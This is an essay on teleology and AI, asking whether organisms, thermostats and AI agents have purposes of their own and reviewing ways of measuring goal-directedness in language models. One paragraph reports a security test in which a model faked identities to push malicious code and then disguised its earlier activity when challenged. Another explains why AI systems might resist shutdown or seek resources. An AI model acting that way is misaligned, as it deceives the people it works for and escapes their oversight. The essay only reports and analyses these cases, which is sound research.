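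The accounts also disagree about facts. One disagreement is whether a flame's air current helps it to burn, which experiments with candles in orbit largely settled. Another is whether xenobots do anything a stirrer couldn't, which someone could test with a stirrer. The most important is whether a developing animal corrects its form by reference to a target, because behavioural theorists and supporters of agency both need to know how far growth adjusts towards an end state.

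Jones and colleagues' two drugs could help to answer that. Researchers could deform tadpoles' faces with thioridazine, then give half of them ivermectin during the weeks when the deformities usually go away. If the correction stopped, ivermectin would probably be blocking whatever produces the correction. If it continued, the deformities that ivermectin causes would more likely be a kind that tadpoles can't correct.

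A harder experiment would test for the target itself. Surgeons could move the same piece of cartilage the same distance in different directions. If growth only follows fixed local rules, some displacements should shrink and others grow. If a target guides it, they should all shrink, by different routes. Researchers could then look for a treatment that changes the target. There is a precedent in flatworms, where briefly blocking the connections between a worm's cells gave it a lasting tendency to regrow two heads. If treated tadpoles reached the same new shape from every starting position, it would be hard to deny that something in them stores where the parts should go.

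## Whether machines can have purposes of their own

A thermostat also stores a target, shown on its dial. Unlike with tadpoles, people usually know who set a machine's target and why, which makes it easier to see what each account of purpose requires.

### A thermostat, a vacuum cleaner and an AI agent

An ordinary thermostat switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A robot vacuum cleaner steers round the furniture and drives back to its dock when the battery runs low. An AI agent usually consists of a language model (a large neural network trained on text) and software that lets the model act, for example by running programs or searching the web. Someone gives the agent a task in words. It acts, takes in the result and acts again until it completes the task or stops without doing so.

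On the feedback accounts, all three are goal-directed, because each corrects errors and can reach its end from many starting points. They also meet Nagel's extra condition, since nothing in physics makes a heater come on just because a room is cold. Dennett would count the goals as real if attributing them helps us predict what the machine will do. On Cummins's account, all three can have functions, relative to whatever someone wants to explain. Feser would treat them like Tarzan's hammock, which is made of vines that have no natural end of being a bed. Conducting electricity is a natural end of the copper in the wiring, but keeping a room at 20 degrees is not.

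Organisational theorists have to say that none of the three has a purpose of its own, because none makes or repairs the parts it depends on. The vacuum cleaner comes closest, since docking recharges the battery it needs to dock. But the charge is fuel, not a part, and the cleaner does nothing to maintain its wheels, motors or brushes. The AI agent runs on chips that people make, install and replace. Its network is a file of numbers, so someone can store it for a year and then restart the agent exactly as it was, whereas a mouse has to keep rebuilding itself to remain a mouse.

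A successful AI agent lacks closure because people maintain it, although it might seem to keep itself going indirectly, since customers pay for it and its owners spend some of the money on electricity and new chips. By Wright's formula, it would then be there because of what it does. A popular make of hammer stays on sale for the same reason, and it lacks closure too. Wheat also depends on farmers, but once a farmer has sown it, it builds its own roots and leaves.

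### Whether training counts as selection

The selected-effect theory applies to thermostats easily enough. Manufacturers keep copying a design because earlier thermostats of that design kept rooms warm, so keeping rooms warm is the function of the new ones too. The theory is harder to apply to trained networks, because nobody designs their inner workings.

Engineers begin with a network whose connections have random strengths. In supervised learning, they give it an example, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust every connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In reinforcement learning, the network produces actions, a program scores the results, and the adjustments make high-scoring actions more likely.

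Synapses have functions in Garson's version of the theory because some outlast others in a population thanks to what they do. The connections in an artificial neural network fit this account less well, because supervised learning adjusts them all by calculation and none has to outlast another. Reinforcement learning looks more like selection, since the network tries different actions and the rewarded ones become more common, like the piercing cry in Garson's example of the infant. But the population then consists of actions, not connections, and it isn't obvious that Garson's criterion allows for that.

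Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, but for another reason. Systems trained either way pass a test for agency that he takes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, because they have learned to give outputs selectively in response to inputs. But only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how an output changes later inputs. A chess program that learns by copying experts may give up its queen where experts do, while one that learns by playing gives up its queen because the positions that follow tend to lead to a win. Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement are agents and that those trained by supervised learning are not. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems which use a model of their surroundings to search ahead have a more advanced form of agency. Developers commonly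 train language models to predict text and then apply reinforcement learning, so on Butlin's view the later stage matters more for agency.

Haidemariam (2026) objects in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* that selection-based accounts fit artificial systems imperfectly, because engineers arrange the selection. This doesn't seem to matter much, since Garson already accepts that breeders' choices gave sugar beets some of their functions.

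Engineers choose how a network is scored, but not the behavior it learns in order to score well. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. If training counts as selection, running right had become a function that nobody intended, though only as a means of reaching the coin. A selected-effect theorist would therefore say that the program failed when it missed the coin. Someone who watched only the new levels would say that its goal was the right-hand end and that it succeeded.

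Even if trained networks have functions that no one intended, those functions don't necessarily benefit the networks. Getting coins doesn't benefit the program, just as the *t* haplotype doesn't benefit the mouse.

### The case against machine purposes

The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson argued in 2013 that organisms are not machines, because an organism's purpose is intrinsic and a machine's is extrinsic. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) explains that, in Nicholson's view, a user or designer gives a hammer, a thermostat or an engine its function, while an organism's processes help maintain the system in which they occur. Nahas likewise claims that an artefact's purpose presupposes an agent.

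The biologist Johannes Jaeger applies the contrast to AI. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists three differences between living things and algorithms:

- Organisms manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, while an outside agent gives an algorithm its target.
- An organism's physical and code-like aspects are inseparable, while engineers design computers to keep software apart from hardware.
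- Organisms live in a "large world" of vague and ambiguous problems, while an algorithm exists in a "small world" where every problem already has an exact definition.

Jaeger thinks people overlook the outside agent because training sets goals indirectly. Even when a language model learns from unlabelled text, someone chose its task, which is to complete phrases. He concludes that algorithms always act on behalf of a real agent, and predicts that if anyone creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

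Jaeger's point about large and small worlds is partly a claim about what algorithms can do, and that claim looks weaker than it did in 2023. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, describes a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model looked up a piece of software's maintainers, created several fake identities and tried to persuade one of them to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This does not seem like a problem with an exact definition. Jaeger could say that the model was only recombining patterns from human text, but then the difference between organisms and machines would no longer lie in which problems they can handle.

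Software can be separated from hardware, but how this relates to purpose is less clear. Unlike a program, which can be copied to another computer, a mouse cannot be copied. Even if it could, the original mouse would still have to find food. The separation seems to matter mainly because it lets a program persist without maintaining its hardware, so most of Jaeger's case depends on self-manufacture.

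Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that self-manufacture matters because motivation comes from being fragile and mortal. The most basic standard for an organism's behaviour, they think, is whether it keeps the organism alive. Machines have nothing at stake in this way, so they have only the purposes others impose on them.

Denis Walsh is, surprisingly, a co-author, even though his own account of goals doesn't derive them from survival. An AI agent that tries a second method when the first one fails seems to have a goal by his account, since what it does depends on what reaching the goal requires. Walsh can exclude the agent by adding that only something that maintains itself can have goals, but he then has to explain why a beet's flowering or a salmon's final migration counts as pursuing a goal, since each ends in death.

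### The bed and the axe

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, reaches a similar conclusion from Aristotle. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed, and its purpose comes from whoever makes and uses it. Similarly, silicon conducts electricity by its own nature, but people impose ends such as serving users or maximising a reward on an AI system through its design, training and use. Different people may impose different ends on the chips, the model and the service built from it, and those ends can conflict.

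Fourie explains why an AI system might try to acquire resources or avoid shutdown when nobody has told it to. Aristotle's axe needs a hard blade to split wood, and a system with a long task may likewise need computing power, or need to stay switched on, to finish. Staying on is then a condition of the imposed end, not an end that comes from the system's own nature. Fourie adds that some behaviour of this kind may arise by accident, from how training, users' requests and infrastructure combine.

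This is a reason not to treat resistance to shutdown as proof of a will to live. An organism's survival also serves other ends, since a salmon has to stay alive to spawn. But the salmon's body rebuilds itself whether or not it is on its way to spawn. By contrast, if Fourie is right about why AI systems resist shutdown, they would stop resisting once staying on no longer helped with the task.

The comparison with a bed is less apt in another respect, because a bed does nothing, while an AI agent chooses each step based on the last result. The activity that directs the agent towards its end is therefore largely its own. In this it is more like a farmed sugar beet, which makes its own sugar for other people's ends. But a beet the farmer misses goes on to flower for its own ends, and present AI agents do nothing comparable.

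### Whether it matters who set the goals

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) conclude in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that the agency machines appear to express comes from the humans who made them. They contrast machines with organisms, which descend from other organisms, have to find food and avoid being eaten, and make their own chemical components.

Getting its goals from somewhere else doesn't by itself prevent a machine from having goals of its own. Natural selection gave people hunger and fear, and parents and teachers gave them many of their other aims, yet a hungry child still has goals of her own. This holds even when the source has intentions, which natural selection does not. Some parents have had children in order to get help on the farm, and those children still had their own goals.

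Chemists might one day assemble a yeast cell for a brewery, molecule by molecule, that is exactly like a natural one. It would take in sugar, repair its membrane and divide. If the natural cell has purposes of its own, it is very hard to deny them to the assembled cell just because it was made to order. Selected-effect theorists can deny them because the assembled cell has no history of natural selection, but they would also have to deny them to a natural cell that came together by chance. For everyone else, the case against machines having purposes of their own has to rest on how machines work now rather than on how they were made.

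There is a good case that present AI agents have no purposes of their own. If someone changes an agent's instructions, it pursues a different goal. A waiter also brings whatever the customer orders, but he has his own reasons for working there. Jonas would look for similar concerns behind the agent's obedience. Training does leave an agent with some standing tendencies that no particular user put there, such as being helpful or keeping its answers short. On a feedback account, these could count as goals. However, they help keep the agent in existence only by pleasing the people who maintain it.

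Fourie's 2026 paper also describes a stricter test from enactivism, the view that ties mind and agency to the way living bodies maintain themselves. To be an agent, a system must create its own boundary, have standards that come from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros used this test to conclude that current large language models are not agents. It is certainly hard to identify a boundary that a language model creates for itself. The same file can run on a thousand computers at once, and whether that makes one agent or a thousand depends on what an observer wants to count.

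### A machine that makes itself

Suppose engineers built a factory on the Moon. Its solar panels power furnaces that produce metal and glass, which robots use to make new panels, furnaces, chips and robots. Each kind of part depends on others for its upkeep, as the heart, vessels and lungs do. A control program moves robots to the panels when power runs low, so the factory also has something like the regulation that Bich requires.

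Under the organisational theory, this factory has its own purpose, which is to keep itself going, even though people designed it. It might also have an extrinsic purpose, such as supplying settlers with oxygen. The two could conflict if the settlers took so much power that the factory could no longer replace its furnaces.

Jaeger argues that no purely algorithmic system can be an agent, even inside a robot. The factory isn't purely algorithmic, because its activity produces the hardware it runs on. Its software would still be separate from that hardware, so it would meet his condition of self-manufacture but not embodiment. López-Díaz and Gershenson more cautiously regard intrinsic purpose as one of several marks of life, which may not separate every organism from every possible machine. They also require an agent to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible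 futures. The factory could do that if its program began storing power before the two-week lunar night.

Nobody has built anything close to this. Xenobots don't show that it is possible, because their cells were already maintaining themselves when people assembled them.

Haidemariam proposes a route that needs only software. He thinks AI systems are beginning to form, evaluate and revise their own goals, and calls the engineered capacity to do this "synthetic teleology". He describes such systems as closed in the sense that they stay coherent as their circumstances change. This is much weaker than closure of constraints, since a program can keep its plans consistent without producing anything it depends on. A system also needs a standard for judging whether a revised goal is better than the old one. If its developers supplied that standard, it is choosing goals much as a company's buyer chooses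 suppliers. The goals could still be the system's own, since people also judge their aims by standards they learned from others, but the ability to revise goals isn't enough to settle whose they are.

### How researchers measure goal-directedness

AI researchers can measure how strongly a system pursues a goal without deciding where the goal came from. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea by measuring how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

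To do this they need to know what a more or less competent pursuer of the goal would do. They use the most random behaviour that achieves a given average level of success, so as not to assume anything else about the system. This is why they call the measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, entropy being a measure of randomness. For a single decision, the model gives an action a the probability

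> p(a) = e^(βu(a)) / Σ e^(βu(b))

Here u(a) is how good the action's expected result is for the goal, the sum runs over all the possible actions b, and β is how strongly the system favours good results. If there are n possible actions, the score is

> the highest value, over all β, of the average of log p(a) − log(1/n)

The average runs over what the system really does, and the logarithms are natural ones.

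Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best value of β is about 0.69, at which the model gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability the model gives to the mouse's actual move is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

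| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.19 |
| 100 per cent | 0.69 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row, which always avoids the cheese, scores as high as one that always seeks it because its behavior is just as predictable from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make scores for avoiding a goal negative. A thermostat that always chooses correctly between on and off would also score 0.69. Scores can be higher when there are more decisions to predict, and a system that can't affect the goal at all scores 0.

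In tests on a simulated agent crossing a small grid beside a cliff, the measure's score fell as the agent's moves became more random. For agents that played perfectly, the score also fell as the target grew wider, because more ways of moving then succeed and success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the target.

### Tests on language models

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with this definition:

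> goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16.5, and they would average 17 if it measured the blocks as well as it can. Its score is its actual gain over random pairs (1.5 centimetres) divided by the gain it could have made (2 centimetres), or 0.75.

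The researchers gave eight language models tasks of this kind with three to five simulated blocks. Each measurement of a block had a random error, so a careful builder would measure each block more than once. The researchers also tested each model on the separate steps, such as estimating the height of one block, to find out what it could do.

All the models took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only part of a larger task. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and noted that it should probably measure several times, but didn't. No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks. In the measuring task, telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter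 made it do worse.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and the tests covered only goals given in the researchers' instructions. Everitt and colleagues mention that training to keep answers short may have discouraged careful measuring, so a low score could mean that a model was also pursuing something else. A working thermostat would score 1, since it always does as well as it can.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside the network. They had an agent based on OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B find its way across grids with walls. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless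 key on it, the agent collected the key about two thirds of the time.

They trained other programs to read the network's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The agent's moves broadly agreed with the map. If training built this map because it helped the network succeed, a selected-effect theorist could say that the map has a function no engineer gave it. The map also bears on the old puzzle about the knights and the Grail, since something inside the agent stands for a place it hasn't reached, which its behaviour alone would not have revealed.

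METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. This impressive result doesn't favour one account of purpose over another, because we can't tell from the length of the work how the agent's states came to be there or whether the work helps to maintain the agent.

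### Whether the score depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a system fits the model a researcher has chosen for it. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be seeking that piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and one can always describe the goal more finely. A real mouse may also be reacting to another mouse that is reacting to it, which quickly makes the calculation unmanageable.

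They doubt that looking inside a network solves the problem. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to tell from the connection strengths which task a network had learned, but that program did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realise the same goal in so many ways that no recognisable pattern identifies it.

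The experiment seems to show less than that. Two networks can do exactly the same thing with very different connection strengths, so those strengths are a poor place to look for a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also admit that their program may have been the wrong kind. Arghal and colleagues did find information about the goal in a network's activity while it worked.

The point about descriptions is stronger, and MacDermott and colleagues largely accept it. They say that their measure depends heavily on which outcomes one considers. Any system that always responds the same way to the same situation gets the highest possible score if one counts its own actions as the goal. But a result can depend on a choice without being a matter of opinion. A city's population density depends on where someone draws the boundary, but it has a definite value once the boundary is drawn. Experiments can also rule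 out some descriptions, for example by offering bread to the mouse.

This leaves open whether any one description of a system's goal is better than the others. Organisational theorists think some outcomes are special for a living thing because its existence depends on them. An observer has no such reason to prefer one description of an AI agent's goal, and can only ask what its developers and users wanted or how it behaves in new situations.

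### What could be good for a machine

Some philosophers think these questions bear on ethics. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor argued that every organism deserves moral consideration, even if it feels nothing, because it pursues a good of its own. He excluded machines using the same argument from origin, that their purposes came from people.

John Basl and Ronald Sandler showed in 2013 how hard it is to include oaks and leave out thermostats. They were writing about organisms that biologists might design, which are both living things and artefacts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

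1. If an organism that feels nothing has a good of its own, this is because its parts and activities have ends.
2. The selected-effect theory gives the best scientific account of those ends.
3. A similar history of selection, this time by people, gives artefacts ends too.
4. So if such organisms have a good of their own, artefacts also have one.

On this argument, dusting a thermostat's contacts is good for the thermostat in the same sense that rain is good for the oak. Basl and Sandler accept this as a drawback of their view. This doesn't mean anyone owes the thermostat anything, because having a good of one's own may not be enough for moral consideration. In a 2019 book, Basl argued that since the good of artefacts plainly doesn't matter morally, neither does the good of organisms that feel nothing.

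Someone who wants to protect oaks but not thermostats can reject the second step. Sune Holm suggested replacing the selected-effect theory with an organisational one, according to which an oak has a good because its own activity keeps it in existence. Thermostats and present AI agents would then have no good of their own, but the factory on the Moon would. Anyone who thinks this kind of good matters morally would have some reason not to switch the factory off. A defender of oaks may accept that, since it isn't obviously worse than saying bacteria matter.

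Other philosophers, such as Peter Singer, think that only sentience, the ability to feel pleasure or pain, matters. They can agree with Taylor that an oak has ends and still deny that it has any interests for us to respect. For them, an AI agent's moral status depends on whether it feels anything. The source of its goals doesn't settle that, and neither does how well it pursues them, since the perfect mouse and the thermostat both score 0.69 even though only the mouse can feel hunger.
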